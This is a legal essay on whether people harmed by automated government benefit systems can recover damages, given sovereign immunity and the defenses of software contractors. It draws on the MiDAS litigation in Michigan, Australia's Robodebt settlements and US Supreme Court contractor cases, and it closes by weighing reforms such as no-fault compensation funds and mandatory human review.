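| Fair Credit Reporting Act | The agency reported a false debt, failed to investigate her dispute, and this led to the eviction |
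| Privacy Act | A willful violation, such as stopping payment on an unverified match, caused her financial loss |

The Privacy Act is her best chance if a database match caused the cut-off. She could then seek moving costs and other expenses, but not compensation for the fear of losing her home. The credit-reporting statute probably would not cover this eviction, because she fell behind on the rent when her income stopped. That statute could help her if another landlord later rejected her because of a false debt on her credit report.

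If a faulty scoring model alone was responsible, she would probably recover nothing for the eviction. A person who suffered the same loss in Michigan could seek damages from the state under Bauserman, so the federal government is better protected against such claims than some states.

She should still consider an FTCA claim if she has evidence that an employee skipped a required step. Before suing, she must send the agency a written claim for a specific sum within two years. The agency has six months to respond. In McNeil v. United States (1993), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of a suit that a prisoner had filed too early, although the agency rejected his claim soon afterwards. A judge would hear her case without a jury and could not award punitive damages. She should include every financial loss from the eviction in the written claim, because the court generally cannot award more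 than she asked the agency to pay.

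## Suits against the companies that supply the systems

The government's immunity often prevents the claimant from recovering damages from it for her eviction, so her lawyer will consider suing the company that built the scoring system. A company has no sovereign immunity and cannot claim the government's. But it can argue that it only did what an agency lawfully told it to do. If she accuses it of violating the Constitution, she must also show that it acted as part of the state.

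### From Yearsley to GEO

Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co. (1940) involved a company that the federal government had hired to build dikes in the Missouri River. As expected, the work washed away almost 100 acres of a farm, and the owners sued the company. The Supreme Court held that the company was not liable, because the government had the power to order the work and the company had only carried out the order. A contractor loses this defense if the government could not validly give the order, or if the contractor went beyond it.

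In Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez (2016), the Navy had hired a company to send recruiting texts and had approved sending them only to people who had agreed to receive them. Jose Gomez said he had not agreed. The Court held that a contractor has no immunity when it violates both federal law and the government's instructions. But the opinion repeated an older phrase about contractors' "certain immunity", and companies relied on it to claim what they called derivative sovereign immunity.

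GEO Group, which runs a detention center in Colorado for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), made that claim. Alejandro Menocal, a former detainee, sued over two of its policies. One required detainees to clean the common areas without pay or risk up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. The other paid $1 a day for work such as cooking and laundry. GEO said that ICE had authorized and directed both policies. The trial judge found no such instruction in the contract and concluded that GEO had developed the rules on its own. ICE had not told GEO to compel the work or to limit the pay to $1, according to the Federalist Society.

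GEO appealed before trial, but in *GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that it had to wait until after the trial. Justice Kagan reasoned that an immunity protects a defendant whether or not it broke the law, while Yearsley protects a contractor only if it obeyed the law. Yearsley is therefore a defense to liability, and an appeals court can correct a mistake about it after the trial. The United States had sided with the detainees.

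A vendor that loses its Yearsley argument before trial now usually has to go through the trial before it can appeal. The officials in Cahoo, by contrast, could appeal twice over qualified immunity before trial. *A Shield, Not an Escape Hatch*, a commentary by the law firm FBT Gibbons, predicts that this will raise contractors' costs and the pressure on them to settle. In *Court rejects ICE contractor's right to immediate appeal*, Mann doubts that the decision changes much about when contractors can appeal.

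Justice Alito agreed with the result but not with Kagan's test. He would instead ask whether making a defendant wait to appeal would harm an important public interest. He pointed out that qualified immunity often depends on whether an official broke the law, yet courts treat it as a true immunity. Kagan's opinion answers this point well. An official who broke the law can still have qualified immunity if the law was unclear, while a contractor that broke the law always loses under Yearsley. Alito also thought contractors could do without early appeals under Yearsley partly because many can claim qualified immunity instead, but the Court has never decided whether a company can.

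### When the agency asks for a result and the vendor chooses the model

Contracts for software often describe what a system should achieve and leave the method to the vendor. The best guide to such contracts is a line of cases about state tort suits against federal contractors. In Boyle v. United Technologies Corp. (1988), a Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father blamed an escape hatch that opened outward, as the government's contract required. The Court held that state law cannot make a manufacturer liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

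1. The government approved precise specifications.
2. The equipment met them.
3. The manufacturer warned the government about dangers it knew of and the government did not.

The Court contrasted the hatch with an air conditioner. If the government specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer can satisfy both the contract and a state rule requiring a safety feature, so the state rule still applies.

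The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) followed the same reasoning. A Taliban operative who worked for Fluor's subcontractor at an American base in Afghanistan built a bomb there, and the explosion disabled a soldier, Winston Hencely. The Army had required Fluor to hire Afghans and supervise them, and after investigating, it blamed Fluor's poor supervision. Six justices let Hencely's negligence suit continue because the Army had not ordered or authorized the conduct he complained about. The three dissenters relied on the federal government's exclusive power to wage war, an argument that would not help a company that scores benefit claims.

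If a federal agency orders a model that finds likely overpayments and lets the vendor choose the data and the formula, the contract resembles the one for the air conditioner, because the vendor could have fulfilled it without making the error. A contract that requires the software to spread wages evenly over a quarter resembles the one for the hatch.

The outcome is less certain when an official approves a model that the vendor designed. Approval can be enough under Boyle, but only if it covers precise specifications. An official who has seen one accuracy figure has not approved the weight that the model gives to a claimant's address. The vendor has a better argument about a threshold of 80, because an official can understand and choose that number. A vendor would lose Boyle's protection if it knew that its model failed on irregular earnings and did not disclose this. That rule is less useful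 against a vendor that never tested the model and so knew of no failures to report.

The Yearsley defense also requires a valid order. If due process requires notice before payments stop, and an agency tells a vendor to stop them before giving notice, the defense fails because the order was unlawful.

### Companies that work for states

GEO did not decide what protects a state's contractors, but its reasoning points strongly against giving them immunity, because Kagan relied on Hopkins, the case about the state college's embankment. In Hopkins, the Court said that immunity is "a prerogative of the State itself" and that the college could defend itself only by showing that it had acted under lawful authority.

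State courts can set their own rules for claims under state law. In Nettles v. GTECH Corp. (2020), people who had bought scratch-off lottery tickets in Texas sued the company that wrote the instructions, claiming they were misleading. The state's lottery commission had the final say over the wording, but the Texas Supreme Court refused the company immunity because the company had exercised some discretion. Under that approach, an agency's approval of a vendor's design would not make the vendor immune.

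### When a company acts as the state

A company may escape a constitutional claim for the opposite reason, that it is too private. Section 1983 reaches a private company only if it counts as a state actor, which it does if it meets one of several tests:

- **Public function:** the company does something that states have traditionally and exclusively done.
- **Compulsion:** the state forces or strongly encourages what the company does.
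- **Joint action:** the company and the state act together, or the state is "entwined" in the company's management.

Public funding alone does not make a private company a state actor. In Rendell-Baker v. Kohn (1982), the Supreme Court held that a private school's dismissal of employees was not state action, even though the school received nearly all its income from public contracts. The Court reached the same result in Blum v. Yaretsky (1982) about private nursing homes that transferred Medicaid patients. In West v. Atkins (1988), however, it held that a private doctor who treated prisoners under contract was a state actor, because the state had a constitutional duty to provide care and had delegated it to him.

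Crawford and Schultz (2019) argue in *AI Systems as State Actors* that courts should treat vendors of AI for government decisions as state actors. Unlike a word processor or a web browser, they argue, this AI supplies the "core logic, justification, or action" that causes the constitutional harm. The people who challenged the Medicaid algorithms in Arkansas and Idaho sued only the agencies, which, according to Crawford and Schultz, had little to do with designing or testing the systems. They also describe vendors taking a system from one state to the next, which can spread one company's mistake without any state employee intending it.

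The article is right that a lawsuit against the agency alone may have no effect on the designer. But its description of the state as "merely a shell" does not fit Idaho well, because Idaho officials chose the records the budget formula was based on and changed its weights. The argument also makes the joint-action test harder to meet, because an agency that had no part in what the vendor did was not acting together with it. West is a better basis for suing the vendor, because a state that leaves notices and hearings to a vendor's software has handed over part of its own duty.

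The "core logic" criterion is too broad as well. ChatGPT supplied many of the reasons for cancelling the humanities grants, but OpenAI did not build it for that purpose, and nothing in the court's account suggests the company took part. A more workable rule would cover vendors that design or configure a system for a particular kind of government decision.

### The companies behind MiDAS

The Cahoo plaintiffs also sued the vendors. The two still in the case by 2021 were Fast Enterprises (FAST), which had coded MiDAS, and CSG Government Solutions, which had advised the agency and managed the project. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan ruled in 2018 that both could be state actors, and he confirmed this in his *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022). The companies' staff worked alongside agency staff, used state email addresses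 and answered to the agency's project leader. CSG argued that the plaintiffs had to prove a conspiracy, but Lawson replied that a conspiracy is only one way to show joint action.

Some of this reasoning is weak. Lawson wrote that the public-function test "plays no role here", then relied on the fact that states have traditionally run unemployment benefits. Shared offices and email addresses prove little, because many ordinary consultants have them. It matters more whether the companies helped create the procedure that the plaintiffs challenged.

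The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan had explained in March 2021 that there was good evidence that they did. The agency relied on CSG to draft its request for bids, which called for a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". FAST configured almost all of MiDAS and built the templates for its questionnaires and notices. Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST's employees had also helped write their wording.

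Both companies answered that the agency had made the decisions. Lawson held that a company can still be responsible if the agency's decision was a foreseeable result of the company's work. The agency had hired CSG for its expertise, so it was natural for the agency to follow CSG's advice. CSG had also given some good advice that the agency did not follow, which was to make clear in the questionnaire's title that the inquiry was about fraud and to state on the form how much money was at stake. Lawson found FAST's argument more compelling than CSG's, because FAST may have had little control over policy and the agency had treated silence as fraud before FAST arrived. But FAST had assured the agency that its system would comply with state and federal law.

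These rulings allowed one due process claim to proceed against both companies but did not hold either company liable. Sutton (2023), in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, ruled for the agency's two leaders without deciding whether the companies were liable. Sutton reasoned that no earlier case had clearly condemned Michigan's procedures. The absence of such a case would not by itself protect a company without qualified immunity, but the companies could cite the same earlier cases to argue that the procedures were lawful, which would be a complete defense.

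### Whether a company can have qualified immunity

In Richardson v. McKnight (1997), a Tennessee prisoner sued guards at a privately run prison who had allegedly injured him with tight restraints. The Supreme Court voted 5–4 to deny the guards qualified immunity. It reasoned that officials need immunity so that fear of lawsuits does not make them timid, but a private company already has a reason not to be too timid because it can lose its contract to a competitor. The Court limited its holding to a private firm that takes on a major administrative task for profit, with little direct government supervision.

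In Filarsky v. Delia (2012), by contrast, the Court unanimously held that a private lawyer working for a city could claim qualified immunity although he was not a permanent employee. The California city had hired the lawyer, Steve Filarsky, to investigate whether a firefighter on sick leave was working on his house. The firefighter sued over an order to bring building materials outside for inspection. Without immunity, Filarsky could have been liable for an action while the city officials working with him were not.

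A large software vendor resembles the prison company in Richardson because it competes for long contracts to do administrative work. An individual engineer hired by an agency to adjust a model is closer to Filarsky. Evidence that the agency closely supervised a company helps a plaintiff show that the company is a state actor, but it also helps the company distinguish Richardson and claim qualified immunity. In GEO, Alito noted that the Sixth Circuit had considered such claims by companies, so whether companies can have qualified immunity is an open question even in the circuit that covers Michigan.

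Lawson held that FAST had no qualified immunity and could only argue that it had acted in good faith. Courts have accepted that argument from private defendants who relied on a statute or court decision that seemed valid at the time. FAST said that it had relied on the agency's instructions and that no law then prohibited automatic decisions. Lawson rejected this because Michigan law already required the agency's "representatives" to examine claims, and MiDAS was not one. A vendor that wants this defense therefore has to check the law rather than just trust its customer.

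### An immune agency and a vendor that blames it

Many plaintiffs still sue only the government. In Tennessee, Deloitte built the system that decides who qualifies for TennCare, the state's Medicaid program. People who had lost coverage sued the program's director in 2020, but not Deloitte. In A.M.C. v. Smith (2024), Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled that the state had violated Medicaid law, due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act. That kind of ruling can lead to an order to fix the system, but the court could not order Deloitte to pay anyone, and under Edelman it could not make the state pay for the months when people had no coverage.

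Suing the vendor as well closes part of this gap. The agency's instructions do not excuse the vendor if the vendor chose the harmful rule itself or if the agency chose a rule that violates due process. The gap remains for rules that are careless but lawful. If a state agency orders a crude formula but still gives people notice and a hearing, the state is immune from damages in federal court, and the vendor has neither violated the Constitution nor departed from the contract. A person could try suing the vendor for negligence, but the usual limits on claims for purely financial losses would apply.

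Secrecy can hide whether the agency or the vendor wrote a rule. When the Houston teachers challenged their scores, SAS let one expert see its system, on a company laptop in its office, with only a pen and paper for notes, according to Crawford and Schultz. The secrecy strengthened the teachers' claim against the school district. But it could defeat a claim for damages against the vendor, because the plaintiff needs to know who wrote the rule. A judge can order a company to disclose trade secrets under a confidentiality order, and plaintiffs can get this disclosure more easily when the company is a defendant.

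The agency's contract with the vendor may also contain an indemnity clause, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses. If the state promised to cover the vendor, the vendor may argue that the suit is really against the state. That argument should usually fail, as it does when states promise to pay their employees' judgments. If the vendor promised to cover the state, the state is still immune. The Supreme Court held in Regents of the University of California v. Doe (1997) that a state university kept its immunity even though the federal government had agreed to pay any judgment. A clause limiting the vendor's liability to the agency does not bind the claimant, who never signed the contract.

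### The claimant and the vendor

The vendor cannot restart the claimant's $400 weekly payments or return her tax refund, but she may be able to recover damages from it for the missed benefits and the eviction. Her chances depend on which government hired the vendor and who chose the setting that harmed her.

| What happened | Her best claim against the company | The company's main answer |
|---|---|---|
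| A state's vendor set the program to stop payments before notice | Section 1983 | It is not a state actor |
| A state agency told the vendor to do so | Section 1983 | The agency caused the loss |
| A federal agency's vendor made a coding error | Negligence | It owed her no duty to prevent a financial loss |
| A federal agency lawfully chose the threshold | Probably none | Yearsley |

A plaintiff's position is much weaker against a company that supplies a federal agency. Section 1983 does not apply to the company, and in Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko (2001) the Supreme Court refused to let a federal prisoner seek damages under the Constitution from a private company. The Federal Tort Claims Act does not cover a contractor's negligence either, so the plaintiff would have to rely on state tort law.

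She could sue a state's vendor for the $8,000 and the cost of the eviction, and a jury could add punitive damages. She would also have more time to sue. Michigan's deadline is three years for a Section 1983 suit and six months for a claim against the state like Bauserman's. Courts generally hold a company, like a city, liable under Section 1983 only for its own policy or custom, but a setting that the company applied to every file should satisfy that rule.

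If a plaintiff does not know who chose the setting, she should sue both the vendor and the director who approved the system. She should ask for the contract, the configuration records and the emails about them before the agency or vendor replaces the software.

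## Whether the reasons for immunity hold when software decides

Courts justify state immunity partly by its history, but Justice Kennedy also gave practical reasons in his opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Alden*. He argued that private suits threaten a state's finances, offend its dignity, take spending decisions away from its voters, and let judges interfere with how it governs. *Alden* did not involve automated decisions, and some of these reasons apply to them better than others.

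Scholars disagree about whether the resulting law is tolerable. Weinberg (2001), in *Of Sovereignty and Union*, calls it "intellectually unfounded and unjust" and argues that the other remedies *Alden* leaves open can be inadequate or illusory. Young (2024), in *State Sovereign Immunity After the Revolution*, concedes that the law makes little textual, historical or conceptual sense but defends it as "rough justice" that protects states from financial disaster while holding them accountable for most everyday violations. Automated decisions challenge both parts of that defense, because one mistake can expose a state to very large claims and leave a great many people without a remedy.

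### Protecting the treasury

Kennedy wrote that many states would have become insolvent in the 1780s without immunity. He thought that even today, unlimited suits for compensation, lawyers' fees and punitive damages "could create staggering burdens".

Software makes this fear more realistic. A caseworker who misreads a file creates one claim, but a wrong rule in a program creates the same claim in every file the program applies it to. Michigan paid $20 million to settle with some of the roughly 40,000 people wrongly accused through MiDAS. Paying all of them the same average sum would have cost about $270 million, a serious expense but not a ruinous one for a state that spends about $80 billion a year, including federal money.

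The same multiplication strengthens the case for compensation. If the state does not pay, thousands of households bear losses, such as eviction, that they are far less able to absorb than the state is. Defenders of immunity can answer that a benefits department may pay by cutting other people's benefits, which is a good argument for capping awards or letting a state pay over several years, but a weak one for paying nothing. It is no argument against returning the claimant's $1,500 tax refund, which was never the state's money.

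### What Robodebt cost

The best evidence on cost comes from Australia, where the federal government ran a debt-recovery program known as Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019. The program took a person's income from tax office records and spread it evenly over a period, the same mistake MiDAS had made with weeks. It then compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight while receiving benefits. If the person did not explain the difference, the government declared a debt and collected it from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

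The government eventually admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts that rested on averaging alone. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) sets out most of the sums.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debts unlawfully claimed from about 433,000 people | At least A$1.763 billion |
| The part collected, from about 381,000 people | About A$751 million |
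| First settlement, 2021 | About A$112 million |
| Further compensation, approved in June 2026 | Up to A$475 million |
| Legal and administrative costs of the second settlement | Up to A$73.5 million |

By the time of the first settlement, the government had refunded A$707.9 million of what it had collected and promised to refund the rest, according to Maurice Blackburn's *Robodebt class action settlement approved*.

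The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so it seems to include about A$1 billion that the government never collected. The refunds only returned money the government had no right to take. Compensation and costs come to about A$660 million at most, less than a thousandth of Australia's annual federal spending.

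The government could have avoided much of that bill. Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging, and the government had legal advice that it was unlawful. A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017, yet the government kept it running for almost three more years. One fault can create thousands of claims, but an agency will face fewer if it stops when warned.

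Victims will receive modest sums from the second settlement. About 125,000 people registered, which works out at roughly A$3,500 each after the litigation funder takes its A$35 million commission. Relatives can claim if they developed a psychiatric illness because of a death to which a debt contributed. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who want an individual assessment will not be paid before mid-2028.

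### The limits of the comparison

Australia's Judiciary Act 1903 gives people who sue the federal government, as nearly as possible, the same rights as if they were suing a private person. Robodebt is therefore a fair test of the prediction that allowing such suits would ruin governments financially, and the settlement did not ruin Australia's. But it was one case against a national government. A small American state that has to balance its budget could find two or three such settlements much harder to manage.

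The Australian case also shows that a government without immunity can still have a good defense. In 2021 the judge thought the plaintiffs' negligence claim was weak because the government probably owed them no duty of care, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. One of his reasons was that benefits law already provided for administrative review.

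The second settlement added a claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires plaintiffs to show that an official knew an act was unlawful and likely to cause harm, or was recklessly indifferent to both. The plaintiffs could make this claim only because the Royal Commission had published thousands of documents that they had not seen in 2021. Jonathan Beach, the judge in 2026, thought that once they proved misfeasance by the officials, making the government pay for it would be "smooth sailing". An American state is immune in federal court from being made to pay for its officials' misfeasance in this way. Neither settlement decided whether a government owes damages for software that officials designed carelessly but in good faith.

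Ng (2025), in *Technology and Public Law*, notes that Australia has no significant constitutional rights protections, so people there depend on ordinary administrative law, whereas an American claimant can start from due process. Robodebt was also a national government program, so it cannot be used to test Kennedy's objection to one government exposing another to lawsuits.

Robodebt does not show that the threat of damages keeps officials careful, either. The Australian government ran the scheme for more than four years even though people could sue it throughout. The class action began in the month the scheme ended, but a court also found the basis for the debts irrational that year, so it is hard to tell how much the prospect of paying compensation contributed to ending it.

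### The dignity of the state

Kennedy thought it an indignity for private people to subject a state to "the coercive process of judicial tribunals". He pictured creditors seizing the treasury's money, or even government buildings, to collect court awards.

By dignity, Kennedy meant the state's position as a defendant, whatever it had done. Immunity also protects a state when its employee crashes a van, though no one decided that the van should crash. On that reading, a defender of immunity can fairly say that the absence of a human decision changes nothing. If dignity instead meant respect for a state's considered judgment, it would be hard to see how it could protect the claimant's score, which no official considered.

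Justice Souter's objection in *Alden* was more basic. He traced the idea to William Blackstone's account of royal dignity, in which the law presents the king as a superior being so that people will more readily obey him. Souter thought nothing could be more hostile to a republic, where the government is made up of its citizens and bound by the same law. He also cited a Roman text that describes it as worthy of an emperor to declare himself bound by the laws.

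Souter's argument is stronger than Kennedy's, and Kennedy's looks slightly weaker still when the decision is automated. A state that relies on a program's output to demand $1,500 from someone is treating the output as its own act. It would be odd to say that answering for the same output in court offends the state's dignity.

### Democratic control of spending

Kennedy also argued that deciding who gets scarce public money "lies at the heart of the political process". A person who wins damages may have a just claim, but so do schools and hospitals, and he wanted elected officials to choose among these claims. Souter replied that a person owed damages is "not a dunning bill collector" but a citizen whose federal rights the state has violated.

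Kennedy's argument applies less to the claimant's unpaid benefits than to her eviction. Her legislature has already decided to pay $400 a week to people who meet certain conditions. If she met them, the faulty score overrode that decision, and paying her the missing $8,000 would carry it out. His concern is reasonable for the eviction, because no legislature set money aside to compensate her for it.

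It also depends on voters knowing what went wrong. The Royal Commission found that the Robodebt proposal put to Australia's Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. It also found that officials had used deception to obtain an Ombudsman's report on the scheme. Voters had little chance of spotting an error that the Cabinet papers concealed.

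American lawsuits could supply some of the missing information, but they rarely do. *Early Warnings, Thirteenth Chimes* (Hershkoff, 2015) studies suits under the Federal Tort Claims Act that courts dismissed for lack of jurisdiction. It argues that these suits can reveal failing agencies, but that the decisions have "extremely low salience", meaning hardly anyone notices them.

A defender of immunity could point out that Australian politics eventually responded to Robodebt. Shorten (2021), then an opposition politician, complained in June that no minister had lost a job over the scheme, although the Dutch government had resigned over a similar scandal. The governing parties lost the election in May 2022, and the new government set up the Royal Commission that August. But people vote on many issues, and the election came two and a half years after the scheme ended. The inquiry led to more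 compensation because the scheme's victims could take the new evidence to court. Under American state immunity, they might have had to wait for the legislature to offer compensation.

### Freedom to make policy

Kennedy's last concern was that lawsuits would give judges control of a state's policies and daily administration. This concern is strongest when a suit challenges the decision to automate at all. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) points out that human officials reach markedly different results in Social Security disability cases, and argues that one shared algorithm may be easier to correct than the habits of a large staff. Ng reports that 10,000 people died in 2017 while waiting for a hearing on their Social Security claims. If agencies had to pay for software errors but not for human delay, they would have a reason to keep the slower and less consistent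 method.

This is a good reason to shield the choice to automate from lawsuits, but it does not excuse running the system carelessly. Qian (2025), in *Challenging a ‘Hurt First, Fix Later’ Algorithmic System*, bases this distinction on a 1970 English case, Home Office v Dorset Yacht. Three officers went to bed instead of supervising a group of young offenders, who then damaged a yacht. The court accepted that giving the boys more freedom was a policy, but held that watching them was an operational task that required reasonable care. Qian likewise treats adopting welfare software as a policy, and processing people's information and deciding their cases as operational tasks. Qian also wants to extend the duty of care to design, because a program's design controls everything it later does.

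But officials make many of their policy choices while designing the program, such as how many wrongful cut-offs to accept to catch one overpayment. Qian acknowledges that English courts now rely less on this distinction. In American tort suits, the discretionary function exception protects even choices that nobody weighed. *From Waiver to Shield*, a note in the Cardozo Law Review, argues that courts routinely misapply that exception, so that even someone who trips on a broken federal sidewalk may get no compensation.

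A more workable rule is that officials may choose freely among lawful options. Setting a threshold of 80 may be a policy choice, but Robodebt's averaging was not, because Australian law required the government to look at what people had actually earned each fortnight. Kennedy's reason for immunity is still a serious one when a design is crude but lawful.

### Consent limited to automated decisions

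A legislature that finds the reasons for immunity unconvincing for automated decisions could consent to damages suits over them and keep immunity for everything else. Limited consent has worked before. *Statutory Reform of the Sovereign Immunity Doctrine*, from the Administrative Conference of the United States, recommended allowing suits against federal agencies for relief other than money damages, and Congress did so in 1976. A state could similarly agree to pay withheld benefits in full and compensate for other losses up to a cap.

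But such a law would treat similar people differently. If two women lost the same benefit under the same mistaken rule, one because a program applied it and the other because a clerk did, only the first could sue. An agency might also avoid the law by having a clerk click "approve" on every result. A better law would cover any rule that an agency applies to many people without considering them individually, whether or not it uses a computer. This would expose the state to more claims, but it would cover the practice that made MiDAS and Robodebt so harmful.

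### A no-fault compensation fund

A fund could pay people without making them prove that anyone was careless. The second Robodebt settlement partly works this way. Someone who lost money to an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without further evidence. Most others can take A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. People with larger losses can submit evidence instead, with a limit of A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. If the assessed claims exceed the money available, all payments are reduced in proportion, which largely addresses the fear that claims could ruin public bodies financially.

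The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* adds that the payments will not count as income when the government calculates someone's benefits. An American fund would need the same rule, or the claimant might lose her $400 a week again because the compensation counted as income.

But if nobody has to ask who was at fault, an agency may treat wrongful accusations as a routine expense. The Australian scheme avoided that problem because it followed years of litigation and a public inquiry. A legislature could reduce the risk by charging payments to the responsible agency's budget and requiring the agency to publish the cause of each group of errors.

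Registration is another weakness. Only 125,000 people registered, though the government had unlawfully claimed money from 433,000. Administration may cost up to A$60 million, or A$480 for each person registered. An agency should send the basic payment automatically when its records already show whom it wrongly charged.

### Human review in place of damages

Another option is to keep immunity but require a person to check each decision before it takes effect. When this works, it prevents harm, which is clearly better than compensating people afterward. *Robogovt* (Ng, 2025) reports that Michigan's unemployment agency agreed in a 2017 settlement to stop using the automated functions of MiDAS without human review.

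MiDAS gives reason to doubt that human involvement protects claimants, because staff who applied its rules also accused many people wrongly. Coglianese and Lai list fatigue and confirmation bias, the habit of favoring information that fits existing beliefs, among the weaknesses of human decision-makers. They also note that keeping a person involved eases legal concerns about accountability. A reviewer who approves everything might therefore protect the agency in court without protecting the claimant.

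Review would be more useful as a condition of immunity. An agency that stopped a payment without properly reviewing the decision would then be liable for the resulting harm.

### Making vendors pay

Critics of welfare software often want its vendors to bear more of the cost. Gilman (2026) argues in *Code and Consequences* that vendors earn large profits from promised savings that never arrive, while their trade secrecy claims keep people from learning how the systems work. The prospect of damages would give vendors a reason to test their software on difficult cases such as irregular earnings.

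A rule that made only vendors pay would probably have recovered very little in Robodebt, because government employees devised the scheme's essential features. Vendors would also raise their prices to cover the risk, so taxpayers would still pay part of the damages.

In *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms*, Bunnell (2021) proposes that an independent state or local agency regulate government decision systems, because trade-secret law and weak public-records laws let flawed ones escape scrutiny. A regulator could inspect a program before it affected anyone, which a claimant's lawyer cannot do. But inspection does not compensate people harmed by faults the regulator misses, so regulation would have to supplement liability.

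### Keeping immunity and relying on other checks

A state could also keep the present rules and rely on appeals, audits and elections. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) point out that letting people contest decisions can help an agency discover systemic errors. Ng favors a combination of legal, political and managerial controls, including ombudsmen and auditors. These methods cost less than mass litigation, and they can correct a lawful but foolish policy, which a damages suit may not do.

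Australia had all these checks during Robodebt. Individuals won their appeals, but the government kept applying the same method to everyone else. Gilman argues that individual hearings cannot fix systemic errors and that successful challenges bring relief years too late.

Even a full criminal trial may not expose bad software. Ng reports that between 2000 and 2014, Britain's state-owned Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran local branches, because its accounting system, Horizon, had shown shortfalls that did not exist. Some went to prison. They had far more procedural protection than someone at a benefits hearing, but this helped little without evidence of the system's faults.

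The British judge Lord Sales (2025) argued in a lecture that no single mechanism can control automated decisions. One inexpensive improvement would be to require an agency that loses several appeals over the same rule to either challenge those rulings in court or apply them to everyone affected. If Australia had done this, Robodebt might have ended years earlier. A state could adopt the requirement without giving up any immunity, but the claimant would still get no compensation for her eviction.
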